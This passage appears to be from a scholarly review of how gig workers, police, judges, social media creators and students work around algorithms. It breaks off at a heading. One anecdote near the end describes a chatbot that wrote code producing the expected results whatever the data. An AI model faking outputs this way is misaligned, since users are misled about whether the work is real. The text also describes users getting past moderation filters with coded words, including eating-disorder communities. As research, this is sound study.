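Couriers elsewhere make similar corrections without telling the company. The Chinese couriers in Bonini and Treré's study learned which areas had tall buildings without lifts and refused orders there until the price rose. They also took shortcuts, some of them illegal, instead of following the app's route. Bruna, a courier in Florence, spent two years writing down the price, distance and location of every delivery. She checked the app's distances against Google Maps and sometimes found significant differences. Couriers also post screenshots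 of their pay in chat groups, because otherwise they can't see what the same order would have earned someone else. They use the screenshots to set a minimum price and refuse orders below it.

This sort of knowledge can make the software look better than it is. If couriers meet an unrealistic delivery time by riding the wrong way down a street, the company's records show that the time was achievable. A company that trained its estimates on those records would set deadlines that couriers could meet only by breaking the law.

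*Taming the Algo* (Nguyen-Thu and Munn, 2024) describes a more patient approach among Hanoi drivers for Grab, a Singaporean ride-hailing company. The study draws on 64 short interviews that one researcher did from the back seat of motorcycles during her daily trips in December 2022 and January 2023, plus ten longer ones. The drivers talked about "taming" the app. They learned by trial and error which of some two dozen services suited them, rushed to meet the app's targets, and kept this up until orders became steady. Their general rule was that this took 12 to 14 hours a day for 60 to 100 days.

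That adds up to between 720 and 1,400 hours, by which time any new driver would know the city better, waste less time and have regular habits. This makes it very hard to tell whether Grab's software rewards long service or drivers just get better at the job. Drivers didn't claim to have beaten the system. Nguyen-Thu and Munn describe taming as partly self-exploitation, since drivers succeed by becoming the predictable workers Grab prefers. But they also think it gives drivers some real control, for instance by making it easier to plan and save for a different life.

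### Before, during and after a job

Cameron and Rahman combined two projects to ask at what point in a job workers have the most room to resist. Cameron drove for RideHail and, between 2016 and 2019, interviewed 63 drivers, many of them more than once. Rahman studied FindWork, a pseudonym for a website where customers hire freelancers such as programmers and designers. He joined as both a freelancer and a customer, interviewed 59 freelancers and 18 customers, and obtained from the company 200 sets of anonymised messages that freelancers and customers had exchanged during projects.

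Workers had the most freedom before a job began, because the customer couldn't yet rate them. RideHail drivers phoned passengers, supposedly to confirm a name or pickup point, and used the call to find out their destination. If the passenger sounded rude or rushed, many drivers cancelled. One driver said that others at airports made up sob stories to get unwanted passengers to cancel. The platform then recorded that the passenger had cancelled and might charge them a fee, while the driver kept first place in the queue. On FindWork, some freelancers refused to start until the customer promised a five-star rating.

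Once work had started, the customer was watching, so tricks usually needed the customer's cooperation or inattention. Freelancers split one project into several contracts, each with its own five-star rating. Some drivers who expected a bad rating ended the trip in the app just before the destination so that the passenger couldn't rate them. These drivers lost part of the fare, and the company's insurance did not cover the last stretch.

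After a job, drivers had few options left. Some who expected a one-star rating quickly gave the passenger one star too, believing that the company would see a quarrel and ignore both ratings. This didn't protect their average, and they couldn't tell whether it had saved them from a worse penalty, so the practice looks much like a ritual. Drivers could also file a dispute, though few expected to win. Some had bought dashboard cameras because passengers seeking refunds had made false complaints against them.

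FindWork's messages are especially useful because they record what people did, not just what they told an interviewer. In one exchange, a freelancer who had failed to finish an app refunded eight hours of pay but held back the code until the customer had given five stars. The customer agreed, so the freelancer's profile would have shown a perfect rating for a failed project.

These examples fit well with the claim that room for resistance shrinks from stage to stage. But the claim rests on the researchers' judgement of what was possible, and they did not count how often tricks succeeded at each stage.

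Drivers using the same app can also relate to it very differently. Knowledge @ Wharton's *How workers create meaning in the gig economy* summarises another study by Cameron, again based on interviews with 63 drivers, about the games drivers play to make the job engaging. In the relational game, they try to give passengers a good time and treat their ratings as proof of a job well done. In the efficiency game, they try to earn the most money for the least time and contact. The app does little to help them track this, so they often make their own tools and sometimes manipulate the dispatch system.

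Relational players tended to see the algorithm as benevolent, while efficiency players tended to see it as an opponent. Some drivers switched between the two games. Cameron had expected drivers to find the work exploitative and was surprised by how many liked it. This is a warning for researchers who set out to collect tricks, since they will mostly hear from people who are playing against the app.

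### Which tricks are fair

Folk norms depend on people talking to each other, and drivers in some places hardly do. Asking drivers to recommend other interviewees was by far Cameron's least productive recruitment method, because most drivers in her American study didn't know any others. In Jakarta, motorcycle taxi drivers had been meeting at street corners and food stalls long before the apps came. Qadri (2023), in *Algorithmized Not Atomized*, traces the drivers' present organisation partly to this history and to older customs of mutual aid. They still gather at roadside "base camps" to eat, charge their phones and swap advice, which then spreads through hundreds of online groups. Qadri found in her dissertation, *Drivers of Disruption* (2022), that these networks also helped drivers cope with the loss of income during the pandemic.

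Bonini and Treré's team interviewed 68 couriers between July 2020 and August 2021, 32 of them in India and the rest in China, Italy, Mexico and Spain. They also followed dozens of private chat groups. Stefano, an Italian courier, forgot to cancel a Saturday shift and afterwards got only quiet time slots. Colleagues in a WhatsApp group explained that his reliability score had dropped from 100% to 98%, and one taught him how to cancel without losing points. Stefano said he would have quit without the group.

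The groups also discuss who is cheating. Couriers' judgements often differ from the company's rules, as these examples from Bonini and Treré's countries and from Yogyakarta show:

| Practice | Company's position | Who loses | What drivers and couriers think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a bot that books shifts | Allows it | Couriers who book by hand | Unfair competition |
| Running several accounts | Forbids it | People with one account | Most couriers disapprove; Yogyakarta drivers who do it say they need the money |
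| Account therapy | Forbids it | Other drivers, slightly | Less bad than ghost accounts |
| Getting a friend to place a fake order | Forbids it | Any driver who receives it by mistake | Drivers it has hurt despise it |
| Collecting food, then rejecting the order in the app | Forbids it | The next courier sent to collect it | Wrong in Italy and Spain; acceptable in India if the courier is poor and hungry |
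| Releasing a shift at an agreed moment so that a colleague can take it | Provides no way to swap | Anyone else waiting for a shift | Ordinary help |

In a fake order, a driver in Yogyakarta asks a friend to request a ride from the exact spot where the driver is waiting, so that the driver's account gains a completed job. If the order goes to another driver nearby by mistake, that driver's account can be downgraded, so drivers who have received these orders resent the practice.

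If the number of customers is fixed, therapy also takes orders from other drivers, but it does so a little at a time and nobody can identify the victim. It also involves real rides, whereas a ghost account can earn credit without any work. Mustika and Savirani report that drivers thought therapy less risky as well as less bad, so its better reputation may come partly from fear of getting caught with a ghost account.

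Whether a workaround harms other drivers seems to predict disapproval better than whether it breaks the company's rules, particularly if the harm is easy to notice. There are exceptions, such as drivers who defend running a second account even though it takes work from colleagues. Much of the evidence from Yogyakarta on this point comes from interviews with these drivers, and nobody has surveyed the drivers they compete with.

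Bonini and Treré explain these judgements with the idea of a moral economy, which the historian E. P. Thompson used in 1971 to explain English food riots. Thompson argued that the rioters, besides being hungry, believed that bread had a fair price and that they had a right to act against merchants who charged more. Couriers similarly have ideas about the lowest decent price for a delivery. Bonini and Treré contrast this with the platforms' moral economy, in which everyone competes alone and whoever performs best deserves the most work.

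Many couriers sided with the platform. Stefania, a courier in Milan, wrote that a good courier has no need to cheat and that the company treats hard workers well. Another, who believed Deliveroo owed him 150 euros, wrote, "They play dirty, I play dirty with them." Most couriers alternated between these views and tended to reject the platform's rules when their pay fell sharply. Some couriers in Mexico and China also used workarounds to help colleagues, logging out after they had reached their daily target so that others could get the remaining orders.

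Bonini and Treré also argue that what counts as "gaming" depends on who is judging, because platforms decide which tactics are legitimate and can later revise those decisions. They are right about how the word is used as an accusation. But a false location is inaccurate no matter who approves of it or whether the driver was justified, and this matters to anyone who wants to use the data.

The published record of tricks is also incomplete. Bonini and Treré left out some tactics at couriers' request, in some cases because the platforms hadn't discovered them yet. They were right to do so, but as a result the tricks in the literature are disproportionately those that companies already know about or don't mind, and the ones that work best are probably missing.

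### Resistance, survival or fraud

Mustika and Savirani describe therapy, ghost accounts and rented accounts as everyday resistance, Scott's term for the quiet evasions of Malaysian farmers. They don't claim that drivers always intend to resist. They also think Scott gives too little weight to making money, and they place the drivers' tactics on a spectrum with no sharp boundaries between resistance, survival and free-riding.

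One way to test these readings is to look at when people start using a trick and what they give up for it. Ms S took on a second account when her orders fell. Ankush, a courier in Delhi, got free meals by ordering food as a customer, collecting it as the courier and then cancelling for a refund. He said he started only after the platform hired more couriers and his orders dwindled. This timing fits both survival and resistance, since a fall in income is also a grievance. Ankush described the meals as compensation, which suggests he saw them as both.

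Couriers who give up income to put pressure on a company are clearly engaged in resistance. In Livorno, a small group of Deliveroo couriers refused all orders from the local McDonald's in protest at its slow service. In Milan in November 2020, hundreds protested against a new labour contract by agreeing to log out together and blocking colleagues who were still delivering. Kejo's case is much harder to classify. He also gave up income, but only because he preferred passengers to food, and there is no sign that he had a quarrel with Gojek over it.

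The account dealers are the hardest to interpret as resisting the platform. One started by renting out his own account when orders were poor, which looks like a way to get by. By the time of the study, he was buying, treating and reselling accounts for much more than his driving bonus. His profit came mainly from other people who wanted to drive, and it depended on Gojek keeping its entry rules.

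The platforms have a reasonable case that some of this is fraud. A driver who fakes a location to earn a bonus is taking money for work that nobody did. A passenger who gets into a rented vehicle is trusting someone the company hasn't checked. Ms W, who used her husband's account at weekends, told customers that she would be the one driving, and seems to have felt that she owed them an explanation. Passengers also lose out when airport drivers talk them into cancelling, or when drivers log out together to push up the fare, as Bonini and Treré describe at Heathrow. Some operations are far too large to be one family's survival strategy. Mustika and Savirani mention a man whom police detained with 41 Gojek accounts, 40 phones and more than 8,000 SIM cards, and they don't count him as a resister.

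Gojek's parent company also disputes that drivers are desperate. Its head of sustainability told Pulitzer Center that most drivers work part-time, that the company offers health insurance and sick pay, and that its own data show rising satisfaction, particularly with earnings. Interviews can't refute this, because researchers who recruit in drivers' groups and at base camps will meet many committed full-time drivers and few who drive for an hour after work. But a company's satisfaction figures have a selection problem too, because they may leave out drivers who quit or lost their accounts.

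Neither side's evidence shows what share of drivers use any of these tricks, or how much they gain after allowing for suspensions and lost days. Mustika and Savirani conclude that the tricks brought drivers a little more money but didn't change their relationship with the company. Open pressure achieved more in at least one case. Before the 2018 Asian Games in Jakarta, a drivers' association threatened a strike that would have disrupted transport to the events. The transport ministry agreed to meet the drivers, and motorcycle taxis, which previously had no legal status, gained official recognition.

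## Fieldwork among police officers and court staff

The drivers' tricks mostly affected the company, its customers or other drivers. Many police officers and court staff also distrust the software they work with, but it makes predictions about other people. If an officer ignores a forecast or a judge dismisses a risk score, the decision may help or harm a burglary victim or a defendant waiting in jail. A workaround that suits the officer can therefore still harm the public.

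### Predicting places and people

Place-based tools forecast where crime will happen. PredPol, one of the best known, uses the type, place and time of past crimes, on the assumption that a crime raises the risk of another nearby. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began using it in 2012. *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017) reports that patrol officers started each shift with a printed map showing boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) on a side. Supervisors encouraged them to spend any spare time in the boxes.

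Person-based tools, such as the LAPD's Operation LASER, rank individuals. LASER, which started in 2011, gave people five points each for a history of violent crime, a known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation, plus one point for every contact with the police. Analysts used the totals to list "chronic offenders" and sent officers bulletins about them, although being on the list was not legal grounds for a stop.

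Criminal courts use person-based tools too. Within days of an arrest, an American judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial, release them with conditions such as bail, or release them without conditions. These hearings typically take about five minutes. The tools compare the defendant's age, criminal record and other details with past cases, and estimate how likely they are to miss court or be arrested again. Eleven states use such tools statewide, and 228 counties in other states also use them, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024).

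Nobody can observe all crime, so the designers of these tools use recorded crimes, arrests or convictions as a weak proxy. Police officers decide much of what enters those records. The tools' output is only advice, and officers and judges are usually free to ignore it.

### Foot-dragging and obfuscation in Los Angeles

Brayne did fieldwork with the LAPD for two and a half years, interviewing and observing 75 people and riding along in patrol cars and a helicopter. Some divisions adopted the new tools while she was there, so she could watch their practices change.

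Most patrol officers said some version of "I already know where the crime's at." When an officer with ten years on the same beat said this, one captain usually asked why there was still crime there. But officers did not always ignore the map. One sergeant drove to a box on the map because it seemed an odd place to expect crime and he wanted to see what was going on.

The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021), an account of Brayne's later book, mentions that some officers made fun of their captain's trust in algorithms by giving him a Ouija board. It also describes an officer who worked from a printout because in-car laptops struggled to load ordinary web browsers. Some apparent resistance to algorithms may just be a response to bad equipment.

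Officers were also wary of being tracked. Every patrol car had a device that could report its position every five seconds, but the devices were off because the police union objected. Officers typed in their locations by hand and self-reported the minutes they spent in the boxes.

Brayne and Christin, in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, compare a large urban police department with a midsized criminal court. In both places, staff resented the algorithms because they feared losing their skills and being watched more closely by managers. They resisted through foot-dragging, or using a tool as little or as slowly as possible, and through data obfuscation, which Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, describes as manipulating a system's data to make it useless. *Algorithms in practice*, Christin's comparison of courts with newsrooms, adds gaming and open criticism.

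An officer who skips a box to patrol a street they think is more dangerous is using a workaround, since they and the department both want less crime. Gaming is harder to identify. Criminal Legal News reports that some officers drive to the predicted box and do their paperwork there. If a visible police car deters burglars, this does no harm, even though it looks like a way to collect minutes without doing any policing. An officer who logs the minutes without going there is gaming the system, but with the locators off, the department could not easily tell.

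### Local knowledge and its gaps

British officers had similar doubts. For *The ‘uberization of policing’?* (2020), Sandhu and Fussey interviewed 40 members of four UK police organisations, including people developing the tools. A chief inspector looked forward to an app that would send officers to hotspots as Uber sends drivers to passengers. He and a software developer expected officers to resist, so they proposed awarding points for visiting a hotspot and for tasks such as checking on a shop with a history of robberies. The department would publish the scores.

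Many officers who had used predictive tools thought the forecasts were obvious. One said they had told him that shoplifting would continue in shopping centres. Specialists in domestic violence complained, more seriously, that victims report so little of it that the software had poor data to learn from. Others pointed out that officers choose how to label an incident and whether to let someone off with a warning, so the records reflect police decisions as much as crime. The most sceptical said they would switch a tool off, or switch it on and rarely follow it. The second tactic would defeat a points scheme that only checked whether the app was running. Much of this evidence is about what officers said they would do, and the researchers did not measure how often they did it.

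In Philadelphia, researchers watched officers use the forecasts. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019), in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*, draw on about 100 shifts that researchers spent in patrol cars during a randomised experiment in 2015 and 2016. The experiment divided 20 police districts at random into four groups of five:

- The control districts patrolled as usual.
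- In the awareness districts, officers heard at roll call where the software expected crime, and went there when they could.
- The marked-car districts did the same and also assigned a marked police car to the predicted areas.
- The unmarked-car districts assigned an unmarked car instead.

The software picked three 500-foot boxes per district for each shift. It forecast property crime for three months. After a break and a new random draw, it forecast violent crime for another three months. The only positive results were for marked cars during the property crime phase.

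Officers complained that the boxes were wrong. Two said a murder had happened a block outside a box and the software hadn't moved the box afterwards. They had also patrolled roughly the same boxes three nights in a row without any violent crime.

These complaints are understandable but don't show that the forecasts were bad. Violent crime is so rare that almost any 500-foot box will have none on a given night, even if it is much riskier than its neighbours. Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no case in which officers in a box came across a crime of the predicted type. An officer in an empty street also can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the police car scared someone off. Officers could therefore patrol the boxes for months without learning whether the software worked, which made it easy for folk theories to form. Many were sure that no computer could predict crime, yet they accepted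 the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same data but left the interpretation to them.

Following the software also conflicted with folk norms. Officers expect each other to take a fair share of emergency calls and to come quickly when a colleague is in danger. Those assigned to the boxes heard calls on the radio that they thought they couldn't answer, and some got angrier with each one. They were allowed to help colleagues who asked for backup, but many didn't understand this early on. The department had also taken the cars for the experiment from its normal patrols. More accurate forecasts would not have resolved the conflict with officers' norms or returned the cars to patrol.

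Some officers found the boxes useful. One had worked in her district for several years and was surprised by how many streets she had never patrolled. Others had time to talk to residents, who told them about recent crimes. The British chief inspector similarly said that officers liked driving on fast main roads and missed hotspots on side streets. The officers' claim to know where the crime is deserves some respect, but their knowledge comes from where they choose to go, and a forecast can send them somewhere else.

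### Judges and risk scores

Judges have much more freedom than patrol officers to ignore an algorithm. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool the state introduced in 2020. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision.

Distrust was only part of the reason. The tool calculates a score from 0 to 18, with five points for being under 21. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission stopped showing judges the score. The form now prints "Additional Information" for anyone at low or high risk, without indicating which of the two applies, to suggest that the judge order a background report. The judges had settled habits about ordering these reports, and many thought they could learn most of what the reports contained by asking the defendant. Several didn't know where on the form to look.

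Pruss argues that these organisational problems explain the tool's failure better than a general aversion to algorithms. Some of the judges who ignored it were enthusiastic about other risk tools. The commission's figures also show no change in how often judges ordered reports. Disuse therefore isn't necessarily protest, because a judge who has never noticed a recommendation isn't objecting to the system's objective.

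Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts in 2022 and 2023, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. The judges used risk scores selectively, relying on them when short of time or information. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said that a judge who had rushed into court unprepared could go straight to the score in the file.

Judges also used risk scores as cover for their decisions. Judge Hall admitted to sometimes citing the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted in jail. When a score didn't support their decision, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave their own reasons. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. In another case, she jailed a man with a low score because he had carried a high-capacity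 magazine, which the tool did not consider.

Either decision might be sensible, but judges face more pressure to detain than to release. A judge who releases someone who then hurts a person may end up in the newspaper and lose an election, while nobody holds judges to account in the same way for jailing someone who would have caused no trouble. Esthappan cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that judges more often overrode scores with harsher decisions after events such as the arrest of an unrelated released defendant for a violent crime.

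In a national survey that Esthappan also cites, 79% of judges reported that they always or often decided in line with the tool. This doesn't necessarily mean that they followed it more closely, because a judge who never looked at the score could still agree with it most of the time if most cases were easy.

### How the records feed back

Officers decide what to record, the records train the model, and the model's forecasts are used to send officers out to record more. This is performative prediction, since the forecast helps create the data used to judge it. One officer in Sandhu and Fussey's study described the effect as "hotspots get hotter". Sandhu and Fussey also describe a 2016 study of Oakland by Lum and Isaac, who found that predictive maps tended to reproduce the racial and ethnic biases in the police data.

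How bad the loop gets depends on where the records come from. Suppose two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, have equal amounts of crime and share ten patrol cars. Out of habit, the police send six to Northside and four to Southside. Each car records five offences a week that no resident would have reported. Software then divides the next week's cars in proportion to all recorded offences, including those residents report.

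| Residents' weekly reports (Northside, Southside) | Offences recorded in week one | Cars in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 30, 20 | 6, 4 |
| 40, 40 | 70, 60 | 5, 5 |
| 40, 20 | 70, 40 | 6.7, 3.3 |

The top row might be drug possession, which has no victim to call the police, so the old habit continues forever and the figures seem to justify it. If the software sent all ten cars to the neighbourhood with the higher count, Southside would disappear from the records. In the middle row, which might be burglary, reports from victims gradually correct the habit. In the bottom row, people in Southside trust the police less and report half as much, so the software ends up sending half as many cars there. Brayne cites estimates that people fail to report between 17% and 68% of crimes, depending on the offence.

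Over-patrolling distorts the data even if every record is accurate, because too many records come from one place. In the top row, an analyst who knew where the cars had been could correct for this by dividing offences by cars, which gives five per car in both neighbourhoods.

This correction fails when officers obfuscate where their cars are. Suppose they log six cars in Northside, but three are parked outside both neighbourhoods. The other three record 15 offences, or 2.5 per logged car, so Northside now appears to have half Southside's rate. An analyst might also conclude that patrols don't deter crime, even though half of the logged patrols never took place. The Los Angeles union had an understandable reason to keep the vehicle locators off, since many employees would object to their managers tracking them every five seconds. But the same data would have made it much easier to find out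 whether the police were over-patrolling some neighbourhoods.

The feedback loop was more direct in Operation LASER because police contact added to a person's score. Someone on parole with a gang affiliation started with ten points. Ten stops would raise that to 20, the same as someone who met all four criteria, without any new crime. Police could stop people for something as minor as jaywalking or failing to signal a turn. The points also changed how officers kept records. One officer told Brayne that the points were why it was important to fill in a contact card on someone every day, instead of waiting two weeks between cards.

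The Intercept (2018) reported that people could get off the chronic-offender list only by having no contact with the police, although the list existed to direct police attention to them. An officer defended the stops to Brayne, saying they showed who was active on the streets, which might help predict crime when combined with a violent past. This may be partly right, but the score couldn't distinguish people who were out more often from people whom officers stopped more often. The stops could therefore have the same effect as gaming the score, even if officers didn't intend it.

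As a partial remedy, Philadelphia's software included a small random element, which the researchers had asked the developer to add so that the software would be less likely to choose the same boxes every day. The random element would also weaken a feedback loop by directing some patrols to places with few records, but this works only if officers go there.

### Whom the resistance protects

Some officers in Sandhu and Fussey's study defended their discretion as a safeguard. They knew that the police disproportionately stop young black men and that a model trained on those stops would lead officers to do more of the same. If the predictions are biased, ignoring them should protect people.

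There is some evidence that human judgement can help in this way. Pruss describes a study of a Pennsylvania child-neglect hotline, where staff who adjusted for an algorithm's limitations reduced the disparity between Black and white children in its recommendations. In Virginia, judges did not consistently follow a sentencing tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences if they had.

Discretion softened one bias in Virginia, but judges there also gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same risk score. In Kentucky, where reformers had hoped a risk tool would get more people released before trial, judges overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, and the total number of releases did not rise.

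Police discretion is also a flawed safeguard because officers' past decisions about whom to stop biased the data. An officer who switches off the software and goes back to intuition may stop the same people.

Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive algorithms move discretion to less visible, and so less accountable, parts of an organisation. A judge who overrides a score in open court has to give some reason, and a defence lawyer can object. But Esthappan mentions earlier research on court officers who adjusted the criteria until a risk tool gave the result they thought was right. The judge then sees an ordinary score, with no sign that it reflects a colleague's opinion. A police officer's choice whether to record a minor stop is just as hard to see.

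A tool can still make some discretion more visible. Researchers found the disparities in Kentucky and Virginia by comparing how judges had treated defendants with similar scores or recommendations. Nobody can make the same comparison for patrols if the department doesn't know where its officers went. There is therefore very little evidence for or against the claim that foot-dragging by patrol officers protects the public, and officers who did it to avoid their managers' attention weren't trying to protect anyone else.

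Open opposition has a clearer record. In Pennsylvania, more than 100 mostly hostile public testimonies led the sentencing commission to remove the most controversial parts of its tool and predict reconviction instead of rearrest. In Los Angeles, campaigners persuaded the city's inspector general in 2018 to audit the police department's use of data. The department ended LASER in 2019 and dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the cost of the pandemic. According to The Intercept, cities such as Oakland, Santa Cruz and New Orleans banned crime prediction software or tools that recognise faces or voices, but other companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, moved into the market.

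## Interviews and forum studies of social media and chatbot users

People who post on social media or use chatbots see only the system's output, such as a view count or an answer. To learn how these users cope, researchers have mostly interviewed them and read their forums.

### Gossip about visibility

People who live off YouTube videos can suddenly lose income when the recommendation software changes, and YouTube rarely explains such changes. For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) followed more than 30 British beauty vloggers online between 2015 and 2018, and interviewed ten vloggers and nine people who work with them, such as talent agents. She uses the term "algorithmic gossip" for the theories and strategies about the software that people develop and share to stay visible and get paid.

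Much of this gossip works by comparison. A vlogger whose views have dropped asks friends in a messaging group whether theirs have dropped too. If they have, the vlogger's latest video probably isn't the problem. This is a sensible test, although it can't distinguish a change in the software from a sunny week when fewer people watch videos. Other vloggers ask their fans. Around the start of 2018, many vloggers suspected that YouTube had stopped putting every new video in subscribers' inboxes. Carly Rowena ran an Instagram poll to ask whether her videos had arrived, and Rachel Levin asked fans to tweet pictures of their inboxes. Levin got 41 images, many of them irrelevant, but Bishop found evidence among them of the change, which YouTube had not confirmed.

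Access to good gossip is uneven. The Internet Creators Guild, a non-profit, gave members a log of suspected platform changes, but membership cost $75 to $500 a year and many of the vloggers couldn't afford it. Some Facebook groups admitted only established full-time YouTubers. *Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) describes self-styled experts who build careers by selling theories of visibility to creators. These experts can make a living from theories that sound useful, even if they are false.

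Gossip also affects what people make. One popular vlogger started with beauty videos because she had heard they did well, not because she cared about beauty. Another, who mostly talks about books, occasionally makes beauty-style videos because they get about five times as many views. Her figures support the theory that such videos do well, but they don't show whether the software favours them or viewers prefer them. Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger, argued that YouTube's recommendations mainly connect white creators with each other. She couldn't prove this from her own channel, though Bishop cites academic work that suggests the same.

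Cotter (2019), in *Playing the visibility game*, studied Instagram influencers by reading their closed Facebook groups from September 2017 to January 2018. Members had between a few hundred and a few hundred thousand followers. Many were sceptical of the theories circulating, and one asked whether anyone in the group worked for Instagram. Some ran what they called A/B tests, comparing the results of two tactics. These tests are easy to get wrong. If someone's ordinary posts get anywhere from 200 to 600 likes, getting 300 likes with one set of hashtags and 500 with another is almost no evidence that the second set works better. Detecting a modest difference would take dozens of posts of each kind.

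The influencers agreed that Instagram rewarded likes and comments, which it uses as a proxy for how satisfied people are, but they disagreed about how to get them. Some believed the software could recognise real relationships, so they replied to comments and wrote thoughtful ones on other people's posts. Others thought they could easily fake relationships without Instagram noticing, for instance with bots. Using bots is gaming, since it adds likes without satisfying anyone. Cotter dislikes the word "gaming" because it implies that only users are at fault, when the platform sets the rules and has a reason to keep them secret.

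Many influencers also feared a "shadowban", in which Instagram hides someone's posts without telling them. They disagreed about whether shadowbans existed, but commonly varied their hashtags from post to post as a precaution. The precaution seems to have worked if the next post does well, and the ban seems real if it does badly. Creators still put extensive effort into working out how the software behaves, according to *Learning the algorithm* (2026).

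### Coded words

Moderation software scans posts for words that may break a platform's rules. Users respond with substitute words known as "algospeak", a term that a 2022 Washington Post article by Taylor Lorenz helped to popularise. On TikTok, people write "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex". Some wrote "le$bian" for "lesbian", which TikTok's text-to-speech voice read as "le dollar bean", so people started to say that too.

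For a 2023 study, Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators about changing their wording to avoid moderation. The creators tried to predict how the software would interpret a video, then changed words to avoid what they saw as unjustified removals while keeping the video findable for their intended audience. They thought the moderation ignored context, made random errors and was biased against marginalised groups. Someone who talks about preventing suicide but can't safely use the word has a good reason to use a workaround.

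The same technique can get around rules that exist for good reasons, a use that would not show up in interviews with creators who feel wrongly censored. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) analysed 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promoted eating disorders. After Instagram restricted some of their hashtags, users adopted altered spellings, which grew more elaborate over time. Posts with the altered tags got more participation than posts with the original tags and contained more material about self-harm.

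Algospeak spreads easily because anyone who watches a video learns the word, but viewers don't learn whether it was necessary. If a video uses "unalive" and does well, that doesn't show that "kill" would have got it removed. So some substitutions are probably rituals. People even use algospeak where no software moderates the text. In 2024 a museum in Seattle put up a sign saying that the singer Kurt Cobain had "un-alived himself".

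### Messages meant for the viewer

*Precarity, discrimination and (in)visibility*, an ethnography of YouTube influencers, reports that they variously see "The Algorithm" as an all-powerful god, a black box to open or a mystery. On TikTok, religious thinking about the algorithm has led to a type of video in which creators tell viewers that if they are seeing it, it is meant for them.

*In FYP We Trust* (Cotter, DeCook and colleagues, 2022) named the belief behind these videos "algorithmic conspirituality". People who hold it treat an uncannily relevant recommendation as a sign from a higher power, delivered by the software. The researchers saved videos from their own feeds, narrowed them to about ten and analysed three, so the study shows that the belief exists but not how common it is. In one video, a woman tells the viewer that she has brought a reminder they asked for and that they are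 going through a time of transition. A viewer who had stopped working a month earlier and was worried about money called the timing "immaculate".

Selection can explain much of this. Suppose the video reaches 100,000 people and 2% of them have just left a job or a partner. It will seem uncanny to those 2,000 people, who are also the most likely to comment, while everyone else scrolls on. TikTok could also find a receptive audience through signals such as how long people watch, even though the creator had left out hashtags and a caption, implying that only fate could deliver the message.

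Viewers often "claim" the good fortune a video promises by liking it, commenting or reusing its sound. In *Algorithmic conspirituality*, Kanthawala, Cotter and colleagues list "injunctive" as one of five dimensions they found in such videos. TikTok uses likes and comments to recommend videos, so someone who claims a message will probably see more like it, which may look like further proof. Claiming also gives the creator more engagement. At least one sponsored post for a shop's prize draw has copied the format.

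Some TikTok viewers are less credulous than their comments suggest. *If you’re reading this, it’s meant for you*, by Cotter, Ritchart and colleagues, drew on interviews and focus groups with 25 TikTok users and described their attitude as ambivalent. For some people, "claiming" a message may be like reading a horoscope for fun.

### The work of keeping a chatbot useful

For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university between May and September 2025. All but one used chatbots. The study describes a repeating cycle in which the chatbot fails, the user finds a way to limit the damage, and the user then justifies continuing to use it despite the remaining risk.

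One student had relied on ChatGPT for statistical programming for so long that they forgot how to set up a basic data table. The student once spent two hours on prompts for a task, then learned to do it in half an hour from documentation and videos. Soon afterwards, a graph stayed the same no matter what data the student used, because the chatbot had written a function that generated the expected results. The student now tries other sources first.

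The table shows how many of the 36 mentioned each tactic:

| Tactic | Students |
|---|---|
| Setting limits on what to use a chatbot for | 35 |
| Rephrasing a prompt until the answer improves | 32 |
| Checking answers outside the chatbot | 31 |
| Giving up on chatbots for a particular task | 22 |
| Telling some people about their use but not others | 15 |
| Comparing answers from several chatbots | 12 |
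| Giving the chatbot a role to play | 8 |
| Splitting a task into pieces | 5 |

Nobody pays for this work separately, and the company can't see much of it. A log will contain the rephrased prompts, but not the 20 minutes the student then spent in a library database finding out that a reference was fake. A chatbot saves time only if prompting, checking and repairing take less time than doing the job without it. One student stopped using chatbots to look for research papers because sorting out the fake ones took as long as an ordinary search.

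The students also had folk norms about acceptable use. One would happily let a chatbot write a LinkedIn message but felt messages to an academic adviser should be in the student's own words. Others looked down on people who cited sources that didn't exist. Sixteen said their institution had no clear policy, so they had to decide for themselves what to admit to. A Burmese student included screenshots of ChatGPT use in the methods section of a qualifying paper. One examiner had to leave the board because they objected so strongly. The student is now helping to write the department's rules.

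Viana and colleagues think the students keep using chatbots more out of compliance than satisfaction, because people who refuse may fall behind. This seems right for some students, especially those who need polished English to publish. But 29 of the 36 also defended their use as efficient, and 22 had stopped using chatbots for some tasks, so many had some choice. Students may also put up with a chatbot's faults and still prefer to have it.

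The sample also contains almost nobody who had quit. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. Students who kept revising prompts or expressed frustration were more likely to stop using it. Apologies from ChatGPT were a stronger predictor of more use the following week than any type of completed task. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students find it rewarding to have a failed exchange repaired. But ChatGPT may apologise mostly to people who bother to correct it, and those people may have been likelier to come back anyway. The models were also much weaker then, so the failure rate will have changed.

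### Prompt folklore

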